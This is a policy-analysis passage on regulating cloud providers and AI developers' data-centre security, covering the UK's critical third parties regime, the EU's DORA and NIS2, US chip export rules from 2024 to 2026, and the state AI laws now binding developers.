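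AI developers can reduce their dependence on cloud providers by owning data centres. xAI owned most of its computing before SpaceX acquired it, and Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic want to invest in their own. Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of Google-designed chips in 2026. A developer that owns a data centre can decide how to guard the building and who may enter. But it also has to learn work that Amazon and Microsoft have done for years. A standard that bound only cloud providers would not cover its data centres.

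### Does concentration strengthen the case for a mandate?

The first argument for a mandate is that one fault can affect many people at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run their own servers, and each loses ten hours a year at random times. If they all move to one cloud that fails for five hours a year, each hospital has less downtime. But they now all fail together, so patients cannot simply go to another hospital. The provider can truthfully tell each customer that its service is more reliable, even though the country as a whole has become more vulnerable, and no single customer has a reason to pay to reduce that shared risk.

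AI could make such failures harder to repair. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, notes that AI is becoming essential to running the power grid, while AI itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator relied on an AI model in the cloud, a power failure could disable a tool the operator needed to restore power. The study adds that as AI gradually replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in.

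Concentration may also give providers little reason to fear losing customers after an outage. Haranas reports that Amazon's cloud revenue was 39% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Microsoft's was 48% higher. Amazon's market share fell three percentage points, but it was already falling before the outage. These figures cannot show how fast either company would have grown without an outage, but they don't suggest that many customers left.

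But concentration also has security advantages. A few large companies can employ specialists that most of their customers could never hire, and they can guard a small number of sites well. After its outage, Microsoft moved some of its own critical services onto a separate fleet with automatic backup, which a small provider could hardly afford. If frontier developers spread their models over 50 small clouds, a thief would only need to find the weakest cloud.

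The small number of companies would also make a mandate easier to enforce. A regulator that supervised three providers would cover 61% of cloud spending. But it might be unable to shut any of them down because too many users depend on them, as FedRAMP found with Microsoft's GCC High. The regulator would need penalties that let the service keep running, such as fines or mandatory repairs.

I think concentration is a good reason to supervise the largest providers but a poor reason to write detailed rules. When three companies serve most of the market, a mistake in a rule that shapes their behaviour will affect most of the market.

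### Would costly standards entrench the same firms?

Much of the cost of meeting a security standard is fixed, so it takes a larger share of revenue from small companies. If a standard cost every provider $200 million a year, Amazon's cloud business, which now has annualized revenue of $184 billion, would pay about 0.1% of its revenue. A company with 2% of the market, such as CoreWeave, would pay about 1.5%, which it could bear. A provider with revenue of $500 million would pay 40% and probably go out of business.

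The worry is therefore reasonable for small providers but much weaker for the newcomers that host frontier models, SpaceX and CoreWeave, which are already large companies. A legislature could protect small providers by applying the strictest standard only to companies that store a frontier model's weights. A small company that hosts shops' websites would then be exempt, but it would find it harder to start hosting frontier models, so the standard would still shelter the largest firms from some future competition.

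Some critics would rather reduce the market concentration itself. In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Asad Ramzanali proposes several remedies. The most drastic, separation, would force Amazon, Microsoft and Google to sell their cloud businesses, much as earlier laws kept railways from owning coal mines. He would also forbid providers from favouring their own products. Providers would have to let customers move data out quickly and without charge (portability) and use common technical standards so that different clouds work together (interoperability).

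Separation would deal with the conflict of interest when Google hosts a rival's model, but it would do much less about outages. An independent AWS would still have had the same customers, the same Virginia data centres and the same software fault. Separation would also take years, and moving systems between owners could create new weaknesses.

Portability and interoperability would help more with outages if customers prepare in advance. A bank with a working copy of its systems on a second cloud can switch over in an emergency, but one that starts moving its data during an outage will probably be too late, and thousands of other customers may be trying to do the same. The larger benefit would come between outages, because providers would have to try harder to keep customers who could easily leave.

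Frontier developers would gain less from free data transfers than a bank would, because a model's weights may take up only a few terabytes. Long contracts and differences between chips are bigger obstacles to switching providers. Ramzanali's proposed ban on discounts for customers who promise to spend a certain amount might make switching easier, but providers could then be less willing to build huge data centres for a single developer.

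Ramzanali blames both October outages on "human error", whereas Amazon traced its own to a hidden software defect, which more competition would not necessarily have found. He wants security rules as well as competition. He would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, and he wants the government to designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure so that it can coordinate the response to outages. Competition and security standards work well together because competition gives providers a reason to improve, while a standard sets a minimum for those that do not.

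### Countries that rely on US clouds

For most other countries, the few providers are also foreign. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, while Chinese companies own just over 5%. The estimate counts chips by the nationality of their owner, so the US companies' share includes chips they keep in data centres abroad.

A domestic data centre does not fully protect a country from faults elsewhere. During Amazon's outage, some customers in every part of the world could not run queries on Redshift, its data-analysis service, because the software checked their identity in Virginia. Some customers could not sign in to manage their systems. Even if a government requires hospitals to keep data within its borders, the hospitals may therefore be unable to use that data when something breaks in the United States.

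A US cloud provider must obey US law wherever its servers are, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 US authorities can require it to hand over data it holds abroad. A foreign government can regulate what a US provider does within the country, as Britain did in 2026 when it designated four US cloud firms for financial oversight, but it has much less influence over the provider's engineers and software in the United States.

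A large foreign market may have more influence than it seems, because large providers run much the same software everywhere. After the October outage, Amazon switched off the faulty automation worldwide, not only in Virginia. If a large foreign market required faster recovery or better testing, a provider might find it cheaper to change its software everywhere than to maintain two versions. A US mandate could help foreign users in the same way, though they would have no say in its terms.

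The alternative is to depend less on US companies. Ramzanali notes growing calls among US allies for "sovereign clouds", which a country's own companies would run under its own laws. A government could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, so that no foreign provider could switch it off. Both options give a country more control, but neither guarantees better security. A new national provider would have less experience than Amazon or Microsoft and might be easier to break into. It would probably also have to buy its chips abroad, since the chips in Epoch AI's estimates come from four US companies and one Chinese company.

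## Britain's 2026 designation of four US cloud firms

Britain now regulates four US cloud firms directly, but only for the services they sell to its financial sector. On 13 July 2026, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle became the country's first "critical third parties", suppliers that financial regulators oversee because many financial firms depend on them. The Treasury found that two-thirds of British firms rely on the same four clouds, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026).

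The government took years to designate the firms. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) recounts that a Bank of England committee began monitoring the risk from cloud providers in 2018. In 2021 the committee warned that reliance on a few of them could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly. Parliament created the powers in 2023, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2025. They applied to no company for the first 18 months because the Treasury had not yet designated one.

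### The test for designation

The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from three regulators: the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets and how firms treat customers. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how essential the services are, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them. The company usually has three months to make its case in writing, and the process takes about six months, with no debate in Parliament on the decision.

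This test measures how much damage a failure could do, regardless of how likely one is, so it can cover a provider with excellent security and exclude a careless one with few financial customers.

In November 2026 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three payment and technology companies to its list of critical third parties, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

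### What the providers must do

The binding text, the PRA Rulebook's *Critical third parties*, is short. It contains six general rules, such as acting with integrity and being open with regulators, and eight requirements on matters such as cybersecurity, suppliers and software changes. Most of these apply only to "systemic" services, those whose failure could threaten the financial system. They apply wherever the provider does the work, so a data centre in Virginia is covered if it runs a systemic service for British banks.

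The first four firms face these deadlines:

| Duty | When |
|---|---|
| Give regulators an interim assessment of their own compliance | By mid-October 2026, with a fuller one every year after that |
| Map the staff, technology and suppliers behind each systemic service | By mid-July 2027, with regular updates |
| Write an incident plan and rehearse it with a sample of financial customers | By mid-July 2027, with a rehearsal at least every two years |
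| Test whether services could survive severe but plausible disruptions | At least once a year |
| Report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers | As soon as practicable |

An incident report must describe what has failed, how long recovery should take and, if the provider knows it, the cause. The provider must then submit a final report on root causes, normally within 30 working days of the repair. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that what it tells regulators and customers is accurate. Under a rule like this, a regulator could have challenged Microsoft's mistaken explanation of its 2023 breach, which the company left uncorrected for months.

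The requirements are what Mitch and colleagues call outcome-based, and some leave much to the provider. For example, each provider must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for every systemic service, including at least one time limit, but it chooses the figure. The regulators explain why in the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), the policy statement containing the final rules and their answers to 62 responses to the proposals. They had wanted the limit to reflect how long banks could cope without the service, but several respondents objected that a cloud provider may not know which of a bank's activities depend on it. The regulators now expect providers to ask, and require them to tell customers the limit they have chosen. A generous limit makes a provider's tests easier to pass, unless regulators reject it as inappropriate.

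The cybersecurity requirement is similarly broad. A provider must take "reasonable steps" to make the technology behind a systemic service resilient, whereas the original proposal required it to ensure resilience. Some providers wanted to use existing certificates, such as those for the international security standard ISO 27001, to prove compliance. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators accept these only as partial evidence, because a certificate can confirm that a control exists without showing that it works.

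Respondents pointed out that earlier failures had begun in internal systems such as DNS, and the regulators made clear that providers must map and test these systems. Eleven months later, a DNS fault caused Amazon's October 2025 outage. A map would have shown how many services depended on the faulty DNS record, though it might not have revealed the software defect.

### Orders and bans, but no fines

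Any of the three regulators can order a designated provider to do something or to stop doing it. If the order is meant to reduce a threat to financial stability, the provider is immune from claims for damages when it obeys in good faith. For example, a provider ordered to disconnect a hacked system for this reason could do so without owing damages to customers who lost service.

Regulators can also demand documents from the provider and other companies in its group, commission a report from an outside expert, and search premises with a warrant. If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can publicize the breach, limit the services it provides to financial firms, or ban it from supplying those firms.

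The Act's chapter on critical third parties does not let regulators fine a provider. It also excludes the usual right to sue for damages over a breach of the regulators' rules, although customers can still rely on their contracts. The most severe penalty is a ban, which regulators may impose only if they are satisfied that it will not threaten financial stability. That condition is hardest to meet for the services that justified designation. A narrower penalty is more credible. For example, regulators could stop a provider from taking on new financial customers for one faulty service while letting existing customers keep using it.

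### How the EU does it

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also covers technology suppliers to the financial sector. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisors published a first list of 19 critical providers. It includes European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, along with IBM, SAP and the data-centre company Equinix. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, noted that Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, was not on the list, although its outage on 18 November had disrupted online brokers and trading platforms.

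One of the three authorities leads oversight of each provider. It can demand information, inspect sites and recommend improvements, and the provider then has 60 days to agree to follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. If the provider refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service.

DORA lets the EU's overseers fine a provider up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day, for at most six months. A provider with annual turnover of $100 billion could pay about $2.7 million a day and $500 million in all. Overseers can impose these fines only if a provider refuses to give information, admit inspectors or report on what it has done. They cannot fine it for refusing to carry out a recommendation, or order it to fix a weakness. British regulators, by contrast, can give binding orders about security but cannot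 fine a provider.

The two systems also differ on who reports incidents. DORA requires financial firms to report them, and one respondent wanted Britain to do the same. The Bank of England and the other regulators refused because a provider and its customers each know things about an incident that the other does not.

### Do an AI developer's weights gain anything?

Neither system aims to protect AI models. If hackers stole a developer's weights from Amazon's cloud, the theft would count as an incident under the British rules only if it also seriously disrupted a systemic service or put financial firms' own assets at serious risk. The developer would have no right under these rules to see Amazon's test results or compliance self-assessment, which go to regulators and financial customers.

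The developer could still benefit when its provider secures systems that banks also use. The regulators expect a provider to treat as covered anything that could reasonably affect the resilience of a systemic service. A sign-in system may serve both banks and AI developers, so fixing it for the banks would also protect the developers. The 2023 breach of Microsoft's email showed how much damage a weakness in such a system can do. But the rules give a provider no reason to improve security that banks do not rely on, such as hardware limits on copying model weights or guards at a site used only to train AI models.

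The Treasury could also designate a frontier developer, because the Act covers anyone who provides services to financial firms. A parliamentary committee's report on AI in finance had pressed for designations earlier in the year, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). Google is already on the list, though for its cloud business, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not. If most large banks came to rely on one company's model to detect fraud, that company could probably meet the test for designation.

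Even then, the rules would protect the model's availability and integrity better than its secrecy. The definition of disruption includes a service "not performing as intended", so it would cover a model that a hacker had altered to ignore certain frauds. A thief who only copied the weights would leave the banks' service running normally. The developer might have to tell regulators about the theft under the general rule on openness, but the incident-reporting rules would not clearly require it.

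A developer can face weaker duties without being designated. If Amazon sold banks a systemic service built on Anthropic's model, Anthropic could be an essential supplier. Amazon would then have to take reasonable steps to ensure that Anthropic cooperated and gave regulators relevant information.

### Cybersecurity laws that cover other customers

Broader cybersecurity laws offer AI developers more protection, because they cover cloud providers whatever industry their customers are in. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states were due to write into national law by October 2024, applies to cloud services and data centres. Providers must take proportionate security measures, warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and report in more detail within 72 hours. For the most important companies, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover,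 whichever is higher.

An incident can be significant under NIS2 if it could cause considerable damage to others, so the theft of a customer's model weights would probably qualify. But NIS2 does not specify what kind of attacker a provider must withstand. The "proportionate" measures it requires could fall far short of what RAND recommends against a foreign intelligence service, and the directive's authority over a data centre in the United States is doubtful.

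Britain has regulated cloud providers' cybersecurity since 2018, under rules derived from an earlier EU directive. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend these rules to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own work. A large British data centre that an AI developer built for itself could therefore be covered. The bill would raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators could use such a fine far more readily than a ban. The bill would also let them designate critical suppliers, but it leaves the suppliers' exact duties to later regulations.

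Neither NIS2 nor the bill lists AI developers as a category. Both define cloud providers broadly, so a developer that sells access to its model over the internet might count as one, but it could dispute the classification.

### Companies' objections to overlapping rules

All four firms publicly accepted designation in the Treasury's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Microsoft and Amazon promised to comply, Oracle supported the aim, and Google expressed confidence in the framework, provided that it came with "effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement". Companies rarely criticise a regulator in the regulator's own announcement, so the responses to the earlier proposals are more informative. One respondent to those proposals argued that nobody had shown a need to make these providers more resilient, and doubted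 that the regulators were competent to oversee them.

A more common complaint was that rules overlap. A global provider may have to explain the same outage to authorities in several countries while its engineers are still repairing it. In November Bloomberg's European director was still asking for "a coherent global approach". The regulators let a provider reuse a report written for another authority if it meets all the British requirements. They have also signed a cooperation agreement with the EU's supervisory authorities, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. But they will not align their rules with foreign ones where they think this would weaken oversight, as their decision on incident reports shows. Some duplication will remain, though it seems a modest burden for companies of this size.

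Twelve respondents said the regulators had underestimated the costs, but none supplied alternative estimates. The regulators expect a net benefit to Britain of £5 million to £62 million a year. For comparison, they cite three incidents at British banks that cost £22.7 million to £387.5 million each. Each incident hit only one bank, so these figures are an imperfect guide to the cost of a failure at a provider that many banks share.

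### A national regulator and a foreign firm

Three of the four designated companies are European subsidiaries based outside Britain, and their parent companies make many of the important decisions in the United States. British regulators can demand information from the parents, but a British warrant does not allow inspectors to enter premises in the United States. The regulators also cannot hold a cloud firm's executives personally responsible as they can senior bankers. Two respondents asked for regulators to have that power, and the regulators replied that the Act does not extend it to critical third parties.

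Under the EU's DORA, financial firms may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within 12 months of designation. Britain requires only a British address where regulators can deliver documents. The British regulators had proposed that a provider with no office in the country appoint a legal representative, but dropped the idea as unnecessarily complicated.

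Britain's main leverage over the major cloud providers is its large financial market, which none of them wants to lose. Seven respondents wondered whether suppliers might withdraw some services to avoid designation. The regulators consider this very unlikely because the costs are small compared with the providers' other expenses and many providers are already preparing for similar rules elsewhere. If the regulators are right, providers will probably accept considerable supervision, though they may be less willing to redesign a global system for British customers alone.

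### Will banks relax their own checks?

A bank might assume that a provider is safe because the Bank of England supervises it, and stop doing its own checks. Nine respondents feared such a "halo effect", in which financial firms see designated providers as more reliable and move to them. That would also increase the concentration that led to the rules.

The regulators answered that designation does not mean a provider is more resilient than its rivals, and that providers may not advertise it as an endorsement. Banks remain responsible for assessing their suppliers and must be able to justify their choices. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) repeats that the new rules do not replace those duties. The regulators also suggested that the cost of complying might cancel out any commercial advantage.

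These replies address the concern about advertising better than the concern about complacency. A bank can meet its formal duty by filing the provider's yearly assessment without examining it closely. But banks will now receive test results and incident reports that providers might not have shared before, so a diligent bank can check more than it could previously.

The quality of those assessments matters a great deal because the provider writes them. One respondent recommended regular reviews by independent experts. The regulators decided not to require them, saying they could order an outside review when a case justified it. The experience of American defence contractors that attested to their own compliance shows the risk of relying on self-assessment. Large cloud firms have far more expertise than most of those contractors, but they have more to lose by admitting a weakness to their biggest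 customers.

### The first months

It is too early to judge whether the regime works. The interim assessments were due in October 2026, and providers do not have to share them even with banks. The regulators expected these assessments to be incomplete and planned to use them to decide what to examine first. The first rehearsals with customers may not take place until July 2027. A serious cloud failure before then would test the reporting rules, but the providers would not yet be required to have finished the maps and incident plans meant to limit the damage.

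## US attempts to put security duties on AI cloud providers, 2024 to 2026

The United States has tried to regulate large cloud providers through their chips and foreign customers, whereas Britain does so through the banks they serve. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and a handful of companies own most of the world's supply. A government that controls who may buy or rent those chips therefore has some control over who can build such models. It can also attach security conditions to a sale, such as guards, audits and background checks.

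The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology.

### Two proposals from 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for US cloud providers, similar to the rules that make banks identify their account holders. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not require any particular protections for the data centres themselves.

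The second proposal, in September 2024, would have required companies to report on their security but not to improve it, so a company with poor security could have complied by disclosing it. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or acquired a very large cluster of connected chips, would have reported to the bureau every quarter and answered its questions about safety tests and how they protected their model weights. The test for clusters could have covered cloud providers as well as developers, and the bureau expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. Officials would have gained information that Thiergart, the SL5 standard's lead author, could only guess at in 2025.

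Neither proposal became final before President Biden left office in January 2025. The reporting proposal relied on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The customer checks rested partly on an order Trump signed in January 2021. A narrower version of those checks returned in a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which lets some chips go to China only if, among other conditions, the buyer screens who can use them remotely.

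### The AI Diffusion rule

The United States has come closest to requiring security at AI data centres with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of Biden's term. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and introduced a licence for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open model, because nobody would have a reason to steal them.

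The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States or 18 partners, such as Britain, Germany and Japan, could generally buy chips for use there without a licence once they certified that they would not pass them on. China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed almost completely shut out, as did Macau.

The bureau set limits for every other country, measured in total computing speed. A single buyer could get the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year without a licence. Ordinary licences could bring a country's total to about 50,000 by the end of 2027, or twice that if its government promised to protect the chips. Fifty thousand is about 4% of the number Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using in December 2025.

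A company that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user", and this is where the security conditions came in. There were two versions:

- A company based in the United States or a partner country could get one authorisation to build in almost any country not under embargo. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing in the partner group and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. A US company also had to keep at least half at home.
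- A company based elsewhere needed an authorisation for each country, and its government first had to reach an arrangement with Washington. Its limit in each country would rise from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these figures to stay roughly a year behind the largest training clusters.

The owner of the chips applied for the status, and any other company that operated them needed it too. Several government departments reviewed the application. An approved company had to report twice a year how many chips it held at each site, keep its records for five years and cooperate with audits. If it broke the conditions, the bureau could revoke its status or refuse it further chips.

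### What a data centre abroad had to do

The security conditions were unusually specific for a government rule on AI:

| Area | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Building | No windows in core server areas; guards on patrol at all hours, or a perimeter alarm with a response within 15 minutes; parts of the Defense Department's construction criteria for rooms that hold secret intelligence |
| Chips | Plans to prevent seizure; hardware and software that detect tampering; a tracked chain of custody during shipping; reports of theft or loss within 30 days; secure disposal |
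| Networks | The NIST controls that FedRAMP requires at its high level, plus nine more; the National Security Agency's advice on deploying AI systems; logs of use |
| Weights | Storage on machines that no other organisation uses; a monitored limit on how fast data can leave through each interface |
| Staff | A vetting plan for everyone with access; a programme against insider threats; no unescorted access for people on US sanctions lists or anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country |
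| Ownership and suppliers | No ownership, control or influence from embargoed countries; no reliance on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based there |

A developer could also send its weights to its own site abroad without a licence, but only if the site met the conditions on buildings, tampering, networks, weights and staff.

The limit on outgoing data resembles the one in the draft SL5 standard but is much looser. The company could set the limit at whatever rate each interface needed for its legitimate work. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company had to restrict access to a narrow, carefully reviewed software interface. For the hypothetical 2-terabyte model described earlier, this restriction would apply from about 127 kilobytes per second.

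The conditions come close to RAND's SL3, which also calls for narrow interfaces and a programme against insider threats. The rule was stronger than the SL5 draft in one respect, because it required an outside assessor to confirm every year that the data centre met the NIST controls. But the assessors would have come from FedRAMP's list, and FedRAMP's review of Microsoft's GCC High showed that such assessors can sometimes find out very little.

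The larger weakness was that export law applies only when something leaves the country or changes hands abroad. A developer would have needed guards, vetted staff and a yearly assessment to keep a copy of its model in Brazil, but had no security duty under the rule if it trained and stored the model in Virginia. That difference makes sense if the main worry is that weights will leak from foreign sites, but many of the ways to steal weights that RAND lists work just as well against a site in the United States.

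### Why nobody ever had to comply

According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until a year after its publication to meet the security conditions on buildings, networks and staff. On 13 May 2025 the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. No data centre had to meet the security conditions, so nobody learned what they would have cost or whether they would have prevented theft.

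The bureau said at the time that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The decision came amid protests from industry and US partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The partners' objection to the list was reasonable, because it left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, a NATO member.

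Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had argued in February 2025 that the limits would push such countries towards Chinese suppliers. In April, Anthropic supported the rule, pointing to chip smuggling, and asked for a lower limit on purchases without a licence. Both companies had money at stake, since Microsoft sells computing abroad and Anthropic competes with foreign developers that would have found chips harder to get.

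These objections were mainly to the limits and the ranking of countries. The government could have dropped both and kept the security conditions for large sites abroad, but the bureau stopped enforcing the whole rule and promised a replacement, which came 18 months later.

The withdrawal also caused confusion about an older rule. Quartz (2026) reported that after the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule, Chinese AI companies might have obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the bureau said that sales to companies with Chinese parents still needed a licence because that requirement predated the Diffusion rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

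### Licences for renting to Chinese companies

The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Earlier rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The same applies if the companies using that computing power have an ultimate parent based in one of those countries. Officials decide each application on its merits.

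According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more computing power than about 760 H100s, counted across all the sites that a provider runs as one system. A data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. A data centre that already served them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Data centres and chip sellers must investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays.

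Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the seller files reports. The rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion rule, including the licence requirement for exporting model weights.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than the bureau itself, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal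 involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

### Checking customers and securing buildings

A rule about who may use a data centre does a different job from a rule about how well the company guards it. Under the new licence for renting, a badly guarded data centre with no Chinese customers has nothing to do beyond checking who its customers are. A very secure one that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company needs a licence. The measures since 2024 have mostly been of the first kind:

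| Measure | Checks on customers | Security requirements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Yes, for foreign customers | None | Not final when Biden left office |
| September 2024 proposal | None | Only reports on existing security | Not final when Biden left office |
| January 2025 Diffusion rule | Yes | Yes, at certain sites abroad | Never enforced |
| November 2026 rule | Yes, above a threshold | None in the licence test for renting | In force |

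Checking customers does little to prevent theft, because a spy who bribes an engineer or forges a sign-in token, as Storm-0558 did with Microsoft's key, doesn't apply for an account. The checks might help a little where several customers share machines, because they make it harder for a hostile customer to get onto a machine and attack the others using it. The Diffusion rule addressed that risk more directly by requiring separate machines for model weights.

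Good security would not stop a Chinese developer from renting chips legally, so controlling customers is the right tool if Washington's main fear is that China will train its own powerful models. The November rule does not address most of the risk that China will steal American models, and the end of the weights licence removes one of the few legal controls on where developers may keep model weights.

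### Why chips are an attractive place to regulate

The Diffusion rule combined export controls with security requirements by offering companies more chips in return for better security. This approach has several advantages over an ordinary mandate, including that regulators have only a few companies to supervise and that those companies' large clusters are hard to conceal.

The US government can already act under existing export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security license sensitive exports and issue rules without first asking for public comment. Both the Diffusion rule and its replacement took effect within days of their release, without a vote in Congress. The government can also use its export powers on a single company, as it did in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

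Export law also reaches much further than most national rules, because it covers many chips made abroad with US technology. The bureau can therefore set conditions for a data centre that a Malaysian company owns and operates in Malaysia.

Refusing to sell a provider more chips is also an easier penalty to use than Britain's ban on serving banks, because the provider's existing machines keep running and its customers keep their service. But the provider cannot grow, and in a market where computing needs rise every few months, that could hurt more than a fine. The penalty works only while the best chips depend on US technology, and each refusal gives other countries another reason to develop their own.

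### What the controls cost

The best available figure for the cost of the November rule is second-hand. AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. That equals about 7% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though the contracts may cover years rather than one quarter. The rule was also meant to stop some of this business, and delayed deals may go ahead once companies have licences.

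Supporters can cite the same firm's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, have reached China. If that is roughly right, the older controls failed to stop many chips. But the figure is better evidence for the new licences in South-East Asia and Brazil than for the limits on renting, because it concerns chips that physically arrived in China.

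The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the Diffusion rule would add 800 paperwork submissions, but it published no estimate of what companies would spend on guards, construction or vetting. Large US cloud providers would probably have found it easiest to comply, since they already ran services that met FedRAMP's high level. A new provider in Indonesia would have had to start from nothing. The November rule favours US companies more openly by exempting them from the licences for the five countries.

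The rule also creates legal uncertainty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, whose clients include companies the rule affects. The firm calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable", so a provider that thought its contracts were lawful may have to defend them.

### Allies, customers and privacy

Singapore was one of the first governments to respond. It called itself a "trusted international business hub", said it did not condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and said it was discussing the details with US officials, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the crackdown could end the region's boom in data centres. The rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties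 such as import restrictions. A government facing such penalties may cooperate on chips and still look for suppliers that Washington does not control.

Customers can also move. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and rent foreign computing only to run them. A Chinese developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each one. Those chips would be of little use for training a frontier model, which requires very fast links between chips, but they would be good enough for answering users' questions. The United States would lose more if a bank in Jakarta or São Paulo chose a Chinese cloud because it no longer trusted its American supply. There is no good evidence yet of how often that happens.

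The privacy objection is strongest against the January 2024 proposal, which would have made providers collect personal details from every foreign customer, including someone renting a small server for a website. Providers would also have had to judge whether a customer's model might help with cyberattacks, which they could hardly do without looking at the customer's work. That would alarm any company that keeps trade secrets in the cloud. The records would also be a target for thieves.

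The November rule shows that a government can limit this problem with a threshold. Customers who rent hundreds of advanced chips are usually companies with public records, so a provider can check who owns them without reading their data. A provider looking for hidden Chinese ownership can still investigate small customers, but it has much less reason to.

### Rules that change with the president

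An administration can issue and withdraw export rules quickly. The bureau issued the Diffusion rule a week before a change of president and abandoned it four months later. Its replacement is another interim rule, open for comment until 19 January 2027, and a future administration could withdraw it too.

That instability is a particular problem for security because windowless buildings, vetted workforces and tamper-resistant chips take years to plan, whereas a company can start screening its customers within weeks. A provider that expects the rules to change before it finishes has good reason to wait, and providers that waited in 2025 saved money.

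Congress could make the duties more durable by writing them into a statute. A statute could also cover data centres inside the United States, which an export rule leaves out. The statute would need to authorise inspections permanently, though, or it could lapse as the chemical security programme did.

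## Laws that now bind AI developers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed a law on the security of AI developers, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have. The EU's AI Act requires developers to protect their most capable models. The three state laws require large developers to publish and follow a plan for protecting their model weights. As of early December 2026, only the EU and California laws are in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois will not require a plan until 2028.

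### The European duty to protect

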